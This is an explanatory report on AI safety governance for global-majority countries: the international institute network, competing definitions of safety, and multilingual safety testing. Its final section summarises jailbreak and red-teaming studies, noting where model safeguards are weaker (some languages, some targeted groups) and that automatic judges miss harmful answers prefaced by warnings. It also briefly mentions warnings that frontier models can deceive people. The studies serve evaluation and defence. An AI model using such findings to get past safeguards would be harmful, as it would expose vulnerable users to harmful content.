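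Kenya's seat still gives it a voice in the discussion and the contacts that come with it. Opoku thinks this is worth a great deal and urges other African governments to seek such seats without waiting for an invitation. He runs an index of African AI governance and openly advocates the Kenyan approach. His best example of influence is a resolution on the environmental effects of AI that Kenya steered through the UN Environment Assembly in Nairobi in December 2025. Kenya achieved that as the host of a UN meeting, and he gives no example of a change it won inside the institute network.

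Thigo has become more critical of the network. In San Francisco he called it a privilege to lead Kenya into the network, which he expected to share knowledge and prevent fragmented governance. In New Delhi in February 2026, he described its structure as a problem. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records him saying that a model which leaves out the global majority, who in most cases bear the brunt of AI, "is not acceptable". He named Kenya as the only member from the "global south", so he evidently did not count Singapore.

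He listed four gaps. Researchers in these countries lack the capacity for red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and the computing power to run evaluations. Existing tests fit their languages and cultures poorly. The fourth gap is in power, because whoever designs a benchmark decides which harms count. He said that "only a handful of institutions should not define what risks are measured". He added that evaluation requires access to models, and that many of his colleagues can only study them from the outside. Kenya had been a member for fifteen months, and membership had evidently not solved any of these problems for it.

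Kenya has since looked for help elsewhere. In September 2026 it signed a joint declaration with Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, covering skills, research, health, education, and AI safety and evaluation. Thigo told Radio Generation's *Kenya, Anthropic deepen responsible AI collaboration* (2026) that one purpose was "strengthening Kenya's capacity to participate in the evaluation and governance of these technologies". Whitehead's *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (2026) reports that the declaration comes with no funding, computing power or timetable. It could still give Kenyan testers direct contact with a frontier developer, which the institute network does not, but they would depend on the goodwill of the company whose products they were testing.

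Membership may have helped Kenya indirectly. Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* reports that Kenya is working on an AI safety declaration with a group that includes Australia and the United Kingdom, both fellow members. Child safety is a particular concern for Kenya. A joint declaration is easier to start when officials already meet twice a year, though these three governments have many other ties.

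### States with institutes outside the network

India is the most important country outside the network. It launched its safety institute in January 2025, two months after the San Francisco meeting, as a hub that relies on universities and other partners for much of its research. The institute's priorities reflect the country's many languages. Abhishek Singh, who leads the government's IndiaAI Mission, said at the New Delhi summit that most developers test their models on predominantly English benchmarks, while India has 22 official languages and no specific benchmarks for them.

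Neither India nor the network has explained why India is not a member. India had not signed the leaders' text in Seoul and had no institute in November 2024, which explains its absence at the start but not in the two years since. According to NIST, the members planned to continue their discussions at the summit in New Delhi, even though India was not a member.

India may not have asked to join. It has put effort into projects that it leads, and it may have little interest in joining a group whose working methods the American and British institutes largely shaped. The existing members may also prefer to keep the group as it is. If having an institute is the test, India now has a much stronger claim to membership than Kenya had in 2024.

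Some countries that are not part of the global majority are also outside the network. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* lists India, Canada, Germany, Brazil and Israel in a second wave of institutes. Of these, only Canada has its own seat. Germany shares the EU's seat, and the other three have none. Brazil's institute is still being planned. Singapore is the only member from Southeast Asia.

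Two smaller African states have opened institutions with similar names, but neither can yet test a frontier model. Eswatini's standards authority launched an AI Safety and Standards Centre of Excellence in October 2026 with a partner called AICE Africa. allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre* reports that the centre will first modernise the authority's own operations, then train auditors and regulators. Its laboratory, which would check systems against international standards while allowing for African languages and conditions, is only a proposal. The partners say certification must wait for proven methods and qualified staff.

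Namibia opened a National Artificial Intelligence Institute in September 2026, with centres for datasets, research, software and start-ups. According to iAfrica's *Namibia Opens National AI Institute Built Around Four Gaps*, each centre addresses a weakness the country found in its own 2025 assessment, including a shortage of data in Namibian languages. None of the centres is tasked with safety testing, and the institute has not disclosed its budget or staff. Having no laboratory is a much bigger problem for both countries than having no seat in the network.

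### The argument about size

CSIS makes the case for keeping the network small. The members want to speed up a young science, and every project takes time from institutes that in 2024 had only a few dozen people each. A country without technical expertise adds meetings and translation work while contributing few results, and a larger group finds it harder to agree. CSIS therefore suggests asking applicants to show a minimum of expertise before they join, and giving the members that contribute most the greatest say. Others could cooperate through bodies such as the OECD or the G20. (Microsoft, which has an interest in governments agreeing on a single way to test models, supported the CSIS paper.)

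Adan and colleagues also suggest that work on some evaluations might be best shared only among institutes whose governments already exchange intelligence and have secure systems. These evaluations measure whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and the test materials could be useful to an attacker.

The secrecy argument supports restricting access to certain files, but not restricting membership. Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States have long exchanged intelligence, and they can do the most sensitive work among themselves regardless of who else belongs to the network. The argument about agreement is weaker, because when the members disagreed over the network's name in 2025, governments with well-established institutes were on both sides.

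Critics reply that a narrow membership limits the evidence the network gathers. At the first UN Dialogue in July 2026, Costa Rica's science minister said that where AI infrastructure is concentrated, the evidence about its risks becomes concentrated too. In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Orembo (2026) argues that a model can pass every frontier safety test and still do harm in a place that the testers never considered. She works at the think tank Research ICT Africa and sits on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy.

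Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave the example of a pregnant woman in Malawi who types to a health chatbot, in her own language, that her waters have broken. The literal English translation is that she has thrown away water, so a chatbot tested only in English could miss that she needs to get to a clinic at once. Testers in a San Francisco laboratory would be unlikely to think of including that sentence. Testers write tasks about dangers they know of, and governments use the published results to decide what to test next.

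CSIS partly agrees. It says developing countries could point out risks that the current members and their companies have missed, and that bringing them in early would be useful. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether these countries need seats in the network or can share their findings with it in some other way.

Kenya's experience suggests that membership alone is not enough to influence what the network measures. The AISI account of the July 2026 meeting highlights papers by the Singaporean, Canadian and French institutes but none by Kenya. The French paper gives advice that is useful to Kenya, on how to test when money, computing power and expertise are short. It recommends settling first which decision a test is meant to inform, then starting with light tests that show whether a deeper one is worthwhile. To influence what other members measure, a country first needs people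 who can turn what local people say, such as a sentence from a Malawian mother, into a scored test.

Adan and colleagues propose three tiers of membership. Countries with established institutes would be core members with voting rights. Countries just starting this work would be associate members, who could join working groups and see some of the shared resources. Other governments and organisations with relevant expertise could be observers. A joint fund would support members that cannot afford to take part.

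Strictly applying these rules would probably make India a core member and demote Kenya, the network's only African state, to an associate without a vote. Kenya would lose influence, but the fund would help it more than its vote does. The members have not announced a fund or any membership tiers.

### Substitutes for a national institute

Most global-majority countries will not have their own institute soon, as Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said in New Delhi. They could instead rely on an institution that serves many countries, and three candidates are under discussion or already operating.

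| Substitute | Funding | Access to unreleased models | Results by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institute under the African Union | None committed | None | A proposal |
| African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security | Multi-year British and Canadian grant, amount not published | None announced | Training and research under way |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Amount not published | None announced | Five projects announced |

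Countries could share the cost of an AI safety institute by setting up a regional one. Adan and colleagues think it would be wasteful for every country to build its own, and mention regional institutes as a way for many states to be represented. *Towards an African Agenda for AI Safety*, a 2025 white paper from the Global Center on AI Governance, a research organisation focused on Africa, calls for an African AI safety institute. If the African Union's 55 members split equally the $10 million that CSIS gives as a typical institute budget, each would pay about $180,000, which most of them could afford.

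The institute network already has a regional member in the European Union, whose seat serves Germany and Italy, so a regional African seat would have a precedent. However, the EU has an AI law that gives its office powers over developers, and the African Union has nothing similar. Opoku counted 16 African countries with a national AI strategy in July 2025 and more than 30 with no clear plan, so many governments would be funding an institute before they had decided what they wanted from it.

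The main advantage of an institution representing 1.5 billion people would be bargaining power. A developer can ignore one small market's request for early access to a model, but would think longer about refusing such an institution. Thigo has asked for a looser arrangement, with regional nodes in a wider network, a yearly red-teaming exercise and a safety report written from the perspective of these countries.

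The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance launched the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security in September 2025 with a three-year programme of research, training and policy work. ITWeb's *UCT opens African hub to lead AI safety debates* (2025) lists partners including Masakhane, a group that builds language technology for African languages, and Deep Learning Indaba, which brings together African machine-learning researchers. The Hub aims to study the effects of advanced AI and test ways of reducing the risks.

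So far its most developed work is on harm to women and girls. The Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) describes meetings with community organisations at which researchers collect examples of such harm and sort them into types, so that others can record and track them. The large institutes do not seem to have a register of this kind. Building one requires no access to unreleased models, but a government could not use it to predict whether next year's model will be better at writing malicious software.

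Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry fund the Hub. An official from the British technology department, which houses the UK's safety institute, said at the launch that people in African countries are the most exposed to AI risks and under-represented in shaping the systems. Canada and the UK, both members of the institute network, are thus paying for African research on AI safety outside it. This may give the Hub a route to the British and Canadian institutes, but a budget cut in either country could end its programme, as one in the United States probably ended the USAID pledge.

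The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is broader and looser. Aneja's group launched it at the New Delhi summit together with a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio and the International Innovation Corps. Its fifteen member organisations include the Khazanah Research Institute in Malaysia and a laboratory of the technology company Cognizant. Singh promised support from the IndiaAI Mission, and Microsoft spoke in favour of it at the launch.

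Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages, with the Collective Intelligence Project and the Indian data company Karya
- a classification of gender-related harms, as the basis for a database of incidents
- guidance for governments that buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, developed with ITS Rio and applied to effects on the labour market
- tests of whether language models give doctors and other health workers what they need

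No results from any of the five appear to have come out yet. The network cannot make a company hand over a model, and the companies' New Delhi pledge to work with local organisations on language tests does not oblige them to work with the network. Amir Banifatemi, Cognizant's head of responsible AI, told the launch that companies face "no penalty of not being safe" and will not give safety enough attention until it has a cost. Balaraman Ravindran of the Madras centre was worried that several safety networks were starting at the same time, in Africa, in China and around the UN, and asked them to divide the work. The Global Center on AI Governance helps to lead both the African Hub and the gender project, so the same few researchers may be doing much of the work.

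The guidance on buying AI is probably the most useful of the five for a government with no laboratory. A health ministry that cannot inspect a frontier model before release can still refuse to buy a chatbot until the supplier shows how it performed in Chichewa or Swahili. To do this, the ministry needs a good contract and someone who can interpret the results. Aneja called procurement an important lever for shaping the market, and a country can use it without belonging to any network.

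## What "AI safety" covers and who decides

A health ministry that refuses to buy a chatbot until it sees test results in Chichewa is treating poor performance in a language as a safety problem. Many officials and researchers would call this a problem of fairness or inclusion. The label matters because AI safety institutes test for the dangers that their governments classify as safety issues, while other dangers usually go to bodies with less money and no access to unreleased models.

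### The definitions in use

At Bletchley, 28 governments divided the dangers of AI into two groups. One paragraph of their declaration, as published by the UK government, covers harms in areas such as housing, employment, health and justice. The signatories agreed that bias, privacy, fairness and human rights need attention, called these issues "critically important", and welcomed existing forums' work on them. The next paragraph covers "particular safety risks" from the most capable models, which people might misuse or fail to control. The agenda that the governments then set for themselves deals only with these frontier risks, so it leaves out problems such as biased hiring systems.

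The same governments asked for a shared scientific review of the evidence. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, wrote its second edition, which covers only "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They discuss eight:

- from malicious use: scams and other criminal content, manipulation of opinion, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons
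- from malfunctions: unreliable output and loss of control
- from widespread use: effects on jobs and on human autonomy

The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, in January 2025, also covered bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they later narrowed the scope to focus on the most uncertain questions and to complement broader assessments such as the UN Panel's.

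The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) sorts AI risks into four groups. Environmental risks include carbon emissions, electronic waste and data centres' use of fresh water for cooling. System-level risks are bias and the loss of privacy. Structural risks include lost jobs, wider gender gaps, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property. Risks to African values include disinformation, election manipulation, foreign influence over national decisions and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. Okolo and Raji contrast these groups, which are based on what AI could harm in African societies, with the European Union's AI law, which ranks systems from minimal to unacceptable risk.

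The African Union's strategy also has a section on safety and security, which uses a much narrower definition. Under it, a system is safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into it and its operators quickly find and fix any breach. The African Union has its own account of AI risk, but it took this section's list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI, published for the Bletchley summit.

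| Risk | Bletchley Declaration | Safety Report, 2026 edition | African Union strategy (risk groups and safety section) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Frontier risk | Covered | Absent |
| Loss of control | Frontier risk | Covered | Absent |
| Cyberattacks | Frontier risk | Covered | Covered |
| Disinformation | Frontier risk | Covered | Covered |
| Job losses | Absent | Covered | Covered |
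| Bias | Broader concern | Dropped | Covered |
| Privacy | Broader concern | Dropped | Covered |
| Environmental damage | Absent | Dropped | Covered |
| Copyright | Absent | Dropped | Covered |

The African Union's list includes all four subjects that Bengio and colleagues dropped. All three texts cover cyberattacks and disinformation, so those would be the easiest subjects for the groups behind them to start working on together.

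In *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, the white paper that proposed an African safety institute, Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025) call for a broader scope that includes ethical, socio-economic and environmental harms as well as technical and existential ones. But they keep the three categories of the first Safety Report, which they call the gold standard, and fill them with African cases. Under malicious use, they discuss police facial recognition in Uganda, cameras in the Zimbabwean city of Bulawayo that activists fear the state will use against them, and dependence on American and Chinese cloud companies. These examples include possible misuse by a country's own government, whereas Bengio and colleagues write mainly about criminals and state-linked hackers under the same heading.

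Latin America has no clear definition of AI safety, according to Maia Levy Daniel of the Trust and Safety Foundation, who spoke at a webinar recorded in Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025). She doubted that Spanish has a perfect translation of the term (*seguridad* means both safety and security). In the region's bills and strategies, she said, it usually refers to duties on those who build or use AI systems to limit harm and protect human rights. Her main complaint was that these duties are too vague to carry out. She wanted the definition to reflect the region's cultural values, and asked for specific rules on the systems that public agencies use, many of them developed abroad, because citizens cannot opt out of them.

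The other speakers at the webinar did not agree on a definition either. Craig Ramlal of the University of the West Indies wanted it to include control over local data, economic resilience and cultural identity. Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, which trains African researchers in AI safety, defined it as preventing harm to society from frontier systems, including present risks that could grow, which is closer to Bletchley's definition. A definition like hers has a practical advantage, because an institute has to decide what to test first, and a mandate that covers bias, jobs, water and culture gives it little help.

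### Who wrote them

More than 100 experts contributed to the Safety Report, but people at global-majority institutions wrote very little of it. The 2026 edition lists 33 writers besides its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. One of them, Kwan Yee Ng of the Chinese organisation Concordia AI, works at a global-majority institution. So do four of the 24 senior advisers, two at Tsinghua University in Beijing and one each at universities in Brazil and Chile. Excluding China leaves no writers and two advisers. These figures are based on where people work rather than where they are from, so they don't include Jane Munga, an adviser at the Carnegie Endowment who has written about Africa's role in AI governance.

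The expert panel that advises Bengio is more balanced. Fourteen of the 29 countries with a nominee belong to the global majority, or 12 without China and Singapore. But the panel only gives technical feedback, which the writers adopt where they think it appropriate. The UK Government's membership notice, *International AI Safety Report*, describes the panel as nominees of the 30 nations invited to Bletchley in 2023, together with the UN, the OECD and the EU. None of the 34 global-majority states that signed a summit text for the first time in New Delhi has a nominee. The United States had one in July 2025 but is not listed in the 2026 edition.

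Britain has a larger role in the review than any other government. It commissioned the review, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and its AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Outside organisations, including the African Centre for Technology Studies, India's Digital Futures Lab and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, could comment on a draft. Bengio writes that the scope was narrowed after "extensive consultation", but does not say who asked for the change. In a foreword to the same edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, ties safety in the global majority to inclusion, fair access to computing power and the readiness of institutions, but the chapters keep to the narrower scope.

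African officials had much more control over the African Union's strategy. The Union's Commission led the work, with contributions from African regional bodies, UN agencies and individual experts. UNESCO gave technical support, and the Union's Executive Council adopted the strategy in Accra in July 2024. The strategy and the African white paper are not independent evidence of what Africans think about AI safety, because Rachel Adams of the Global Center on AI Governance contributed to both. She is the second of the white paper's 25 authors, most of whom work at African institutions.

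### Model risk and deployment risk

Orembo, the Kenyan policy researcher, explains the disagreement over scope by distinguishing two kinds of risk. Model risk comes from what a system is capable of, such as deceiving people, acting on its own, or helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Deployment risk comes from what happens once an institution uses the system among real people. Her examples include discrimination, surveillance, failures in a local language, and automated decisions that nobody can appeal. She accepts that model risks are serious, but says the safety agenda measures them and overlooks deployment risks.

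Suppose a lender in Nairobi buys a credit-scoring system trained on payslips, bank statements and past loans. A market trader who has earned a steady cash income for ten years has none of these, so the system gives her a low score or no score. The software is working as its developer intended, and a test for dangerous capabilities would find nothing wrong. The same system would exclude few people in a country where nearly everyone has a formal job and a bank account. The lender could fix the problem by accepting mobile-money records, and a regulator could require a way to appeal. The International AI Safety Report does not cover the system because it is not a general-purpose model.

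Local conditions affect even risks that seem to come from the model itself, such as helping an attacker break into a hospital's network. An institute can count how often a model gets into a copy of a vulnerable network, but the count doesn't measure how much harm an attack would do. A hospital with current software, offline backups and a security team might lose an afternoon of work, while another hospital could lose its patient records to the same attack. Testing the model's capability also requires local knowledge. Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy told the Brookings webinar that testers should study how criminal networks in Southeast Asia actually work, because that would give a more realistic measure of how much AI helps them.

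The hardest case to classify is a model that passes every test at home and fails abroad. The UN Panel has described machine translations that rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticides". Orembo counts language failures as deployment risks, and argues that when a tested model does harm elsewhere, only the relationships around the model have changed. That is true of the credit-scoring system but less true of the translation model, which was already bad at the language before anyone deployed it. Fluent speakers could have found the fault in a laboratory, but the tests didn't cover the language.

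Most serious harms depend on both the model and the setting, so the distinction describes institutes' choice of tests better than it sorts harms into two kinds. Bengio and colleagues also go beyond pure model risk when they discuss job losses and people's habit of trusting a machine's answers without checking them. A government that imports its AI may find it more useful to ask who can fix a given fault. Only the developer can retrain a model, but a ministry can refuse to buy it and a parliament can create a right of appeal.

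Orembo's strongest point is that many safety proposals assume working courts, a data protection authority with real powers, formal records of employment, and journalists who can expose failures. For example, a company's transparency report is useful only where a regulator reads it and can impose a fine.

### The safety session in Geneva

The first UN Dialogue, in July 2026, gave every member state a chance to discuss what safety should include. UN Secretary-General António Guterres opened it by arguing that safety protections accompany AI across borders when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility. The safety session was about interoperability, or whether different countries' rules can work together, for example by one country accepting another's test results. According to Orembo, this focus left the definition of safety largely undiscussed.

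Scientists at the session warned that frontier models can deceive people. A middle group of governments wanted compatible rules built on common standards, while most global-majority governments talked about power and capacity. A delegate from Pakistan objected that a small group of countries and companies is writing the safety standards. South Africa's representative demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries, and Costa Rica's science minister spoke about the concentration of evidence.

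Compatible rules would save poorer countries money, since few of them can test every model themselves. But if an exporting country checks only whether a model helps with biological weapons, its certificate does not cover problems such as mistranslated prescriptions, and a health ministry could mistake it for a general guarantee. Orembo fears that coordination around an incomplete definition of safety will spread its gaps to more countries.

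The delegates she describes mostly asked to help write the standards. To change what the standards cover, they would also need to propose tests, languages and pass marks. The UN Panel's preliminary report, presented at the Dialogue, gives them some material for such proposals. It found that AI risks fall disproportionately on the global majority, because of weak infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology, and that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources. The Panel is therefore covering some of what the Safety Report leaves out, though it has no laboratory to test models itself.

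### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harms

Some critics go further and say that the focus on catastrophic risk leads to neglect of people whom AI is already harming. At the Brookings webinar, Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher in Australia, accused the AI safety movement of "ignoring present harms and chasing undefined futures" while data centres use up water and power in a region of rising seas. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes the same complaint among AI ethics researchers, who believed that money and talent were going to existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. They also thought that people worried about this risk were better at recruiting students and placing allies in influential jobs. People worried about existential risk disputed that they had more resources.

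*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into three steps: politicians are concentrating on future dangers, this talk is the cause, and present harms get less attention as a result. The paper finds the argument largely unsupported. California's governor signed several laws on deepfakes during the debate about extinction, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. (President Trump has since revoked that order, though not out of concern about extinction.) These American examples show little about countries with far fewer officials.

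Evidence about individuals also counts against the critics. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a study by Hoes and Gilardi in which participants who read about existential risk became more worried about catastrophes but no less worried about current harms. As the review notes, this leaves open whether research funders and regulators can address both, since they have fixed budgets.

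Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, looked for displacement in published research. They used AI models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers, which stayed at about 5 to 7 per cent. Only 11 per cent of the safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78 per cent of the ethics abstracts. This gap is partly due to the classification, which counts most work on social bias as ethics.

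In these figures, safety research grew much faster than ethics research, but ethics research grew too, with the yearly number of papers nearly quadrupling from 318 to 1,213. Most of the safety papers don't deal with catastrophe. Only 28 of the 2,182 are mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, though companies and institutes publish much of that work outside conferences. Ethics researchers have also paid little attention to the global majority. Only 42 of their 4,226 papers are mainly about "Global South" or decolonial perspectives.

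The critics have a better case about institutions. The Safety Report covered bias, privacy and the environment in 2025 and dropped them in 2026. Silva and Oduro also examined the frameworks in which AI companies set out when a dangerous capability should trigger new safeguards, and found that most concern weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The two exceptions they found, from NVIDIA and Cohere, cover discrimination. The summits, however, moved away from safety towards investment and the spread of AI, and economic ambition has probably done more than fear of extinction to push other subjects aside there.

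Supporters of work on catastrophic risk reply that these countries would suffer from a catastrophe too and may be less able to recover. Kraprayoon gave the example of scam centres in countries such as Myanmar and Cambodia, where hundreds of thousands of people work as operators. He expected voice cloning and automated phishing to make the centres more effective, and feared that many governments in the region could not afford defensive tools. A year later, Bengio and colleagues reported that criminal groups were using general-purpose AI in cyberattacks. Segun and colleagues accept that frontier risks are universal but say their effects will be unequal.

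This reply shows that catastrophic risks matter to the global majority, but it doesn't settle how a small government should divide its staff's time. A large safety institute can study biological weapons without taking anyone away from consumer protection, but a ministry with three officials who understand AI has to choose between them. An international agenda limited to frontier risk may well influence that choice. Frontier risk could more plausibly displace other work there than in Washington or London, but none of these studies measured whether it does.

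### Gradual disempowerment

Some researchers hope to connect the two sides through the idea of gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out in 2025. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems do more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to listen to them. This can happen without any machine seizing power. A ministry may hand welfare decisions to software to save money, and a company may replace its junior staff with AI. Each step can look sensible, but together they could leave people with little influence over the economy, culture and the state.

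Latin American dependency theorists have made a similar argument since the middle of the last century, that countries which export raw materials and import technology lose control of their own development. The African Union raises a related concern when it lists foreign influence among the risks to African values. People in a country that rents its AI from abroad could lose influence sooner, because they have no vote over the companies that run the systems. Researchers worried about loss of control and those worried about national sovereignty could therefore study the same cases, such as a welfare office that uses such AI.

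Two of the people who proposed gradual disempowerment, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also helped write the 2026 Safety Report. The report's section on autonomy deals mostly with individuals, such as users who stop thinking critically or grow lonelier with an AI companion. Gradual disempowerment is a claim about whole societies over many years, and researchers have little evidence yet to confirm or refute it.

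The two worries also need partly different remedies. Dependency benefits foreign companies and the states that host them, and a country can reduce it by building its own data centre or finding another supplier. Gradual disempowerment could happen even in a country that owned every server it used, if its government came to rely on machines instead of citizens. Some measures would help with both, such as a right to have a human official review automated decisions, or a rule that ministries keep enough staff to run a service without the software.

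## How models perform in languages and settings that are rarely tested

Critics of the institute network argue that people in countries outside it live with AI risks that nobody has tested for. Researchers can check part of that claim by giving a model the same requests in several languages and comparing its answers. Most models behave less reliably outside English, but the gap varies a lot between models and has narrowed in the best recent ones.

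Most of these tests measure how often a model refuses requests it should not fulfil, such as requests for help with fraud. Some requests are made plainly, while others are jailbreaks, which are disguised to get round the model's safeguards. Researchers worry most about low-resource languages, which have little digital text for a model to learn from. Some of these languages, such as Yoruba, have tens of millions of speakers.

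### The institute network's exercise in ten languages

Singapore led a joint test of how models perform across languages for the institute network, and *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Nine of the ten members took part, all except the United States. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The members started with 699 English prompts on jailbreaks, privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime, and produced more than 6,000 translations. Singapore ran the models in all ten languages. A third model scored the answers, and people who knew each language then checked the scores.

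On average, the human reviewers accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's. Results in every language were within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English ones. Protection against jailbreaks was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, the reviewers accepted only about half of at least one model's answers in that category. Japanese and Korean are languages of rich countries with large technology industries. On privacy, the models did worse in English than in several other languages.

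Reviewers most often objected to the automatic scores for answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful content. One prompt asked whether a lock of a named man's hair could be used for a DNA test. The model mentioned legal and ethical considerations but also explained what the sample would need. The automatic judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it. In one set of 400 Japanese prompts, reviewers found 111 unacceptable answers from the two models, and the automatic judge had missed 59 of them.

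Kenya's reviewers found several kinds of mistakes in Kiswahili. The judge had marked an answer beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as not a refusal. In another case, a model responded that it would not reveal a secret word and then revealed it. Some answers were in English, repeated the question or were off topic. When asked what to do after someone hacks a tax account, a model gave instructions for viewing the account's transactions.

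Mistral Large and Gemma 2 differed by up to 31 percentage points in Kiswahili, but Vij and colleagues call them only Model A and Model B. A Kenyan ministry choosing between them therefore cannot tell from the published results which to avoid. Japan's reviewers could see which model had written each answer, so Kenya's probably could too, which would be a benefit of membership in the network. A government outside the network would have to run the tests itself, which is possible because the prompts and models are public.

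Most results come from a single run, and most languages had few reviewers. Translation also changed some prompts. In Malay, a request to forge handwriting became a request to copy it, which sounds more innocent. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about infringing the copyright of *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are out of date. The finding that automatic judges overlook harmful content when it comes with a warning is more useful, because testers still rely on such judges.

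### Refusals that depend on the target

A model's answers can also change with the group of people that a prompt is about. *Safety Is Not Universal* (Brito, Rios and colleagues, 2026) presents MiJaBench, a benchmark from the Federal University of Goiás in Brazil. It has 43,961 prompts, 25,981 in English and 17,980 in Portuguese. Each is a jailbreak that disguises a request for hateful text about one of 16 minority groups. Each group has about 2,000 prompts in each language in which it is tested, and the prompts use the same disguises for all groups.

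Brito and colleagues ran the prompts on 14 models and collected 615,454 answers. That was too many for people to read, so three AI models labelled each answer as harmful or not. On a sample of 2,112 answers that human experts had also labelled, the models' majority label matched the experts' label 90.5 per cent of the time.

Within a single model, the rate of safe answers varied by up to 42 per cent depending on which group the prompt targeted. Qwen-3 32B, a Chinese model, resisted 31 per cent of the prompts about Black people, but only 8 per cent of those about people with physical disabilities and 7 per cent of those about people with mental disabilities. The rates are low because all the prompts are jailbreaks. Models also protected Mexicans much better than Chinese people, although both are frequent targets of xenophobia. Brito and colleagues suspect that models have learned which groups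 feature most in American public debate rather than a general idea of what hatred is.

The groups ranked in much the same order in Portuguese as in English, but the differences between them were smaller. The models' average for prompts about Black people was 12.3 points above their overall mean in English and 4.9 points above it in Portuguese. For prompts about disabled people, the average was 8.1 points below the mean in English and 4.1 points below it in Portuguese. MiJaBench is therefore evidence that safeguards are uneven between groups, but not that they are weaker for Portuguese speakers. The comparison between languages is also rough, because the English and Portuguese halves draw on different collections of hateful text and cover partly different groups.

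Further training can reduce the problem. Brito and colleagues trained a small Llama model on examples of good refusals, leaving out all those about Native Americans. Its rate of safe answers to the prompts about Native Americans still rose from 32 to 73 per cent. They did not check whether the model had also begun to refuse innocent questions, which would harm the same groups. An AI model wrote the prompts, so they may differ from what real abusers type. Most of the 14 models were small, and developers have since replaced them.

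### Refusing, answering and not understanding

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed of the recent tests in African languages, put harmful requests to 16 models in English, Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Kiswahili and Yoruba. For most of the African languages, the benchmark has 986 prompts, some of them harmless. Many prompts refer to local places and institutions. Two translators per language corrected machine translations. GPT-4.1 sorted the answers into harmful ones, refusals and "deflections", in which the model neither helped nor refused, usually because it had not understood the request.

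Averaged over the models, harmful answers rose only from 15.8 per cent in English to 17.2 per cent in six of the African languages. Refusals fell from 78.1 to 62.7 per cent, and deflections more than tripled, from 6.1 to 20.1 per cent. The main difference was weaker comprehension. A company that met its New Delhi pledge on multilingual testing by publishing only its rate of harmful answers could report almost no gap and omit the larger problem of comprehension.

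A model can appear safe in a language because it understands that language poorly. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) compares six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. One of them, Aya 101, gave far fewer harmful answers in Yoruba than in English, but it scored only 0.28 out of 1 for understanding Yoruba. GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba better, and its harm score rose from 0.18 in English to 0.41 in Yoruba.

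A model that improves at a language may become more dangerous in it for a time. Between Grok-3 and Grok-4.3, deflections of locally written Amharic prompts fell from about 50 to 27 per cent, while harmful answers rose from 13 to 18 per cent. *Aligned in Form, Not in Meaning* (2026) describes a similar problem in five smaller commercial models, which could understand derogatory speech in Bangla but handled it with less restraint than in better-resourced languages.

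Human checks suggest that all these figures should be read with caution. Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label a sample of 1,500 answers in total. As a judge, GPT-4.1 agreed with the majority label on 80 per cent of the Kiswahili answers, 66 per cent of the Chichewa and 57 per cent of the Amharic. Newer AI judges did only slightly better on average. A gap of a few points between two models' Amharic scores may therefore not reflect a real difference between the models.

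*LSR* (2026), a smaller test, reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90 per cent of harmful prompts in English and between 35 and 55 per cent in West African languages. It used 14 prompts per language, so a single answer moves the result by about seven percentage points, but the drop is too large for one or two answers to explain. The benchmark runs on Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, so any institute could add prompts and repeat it.

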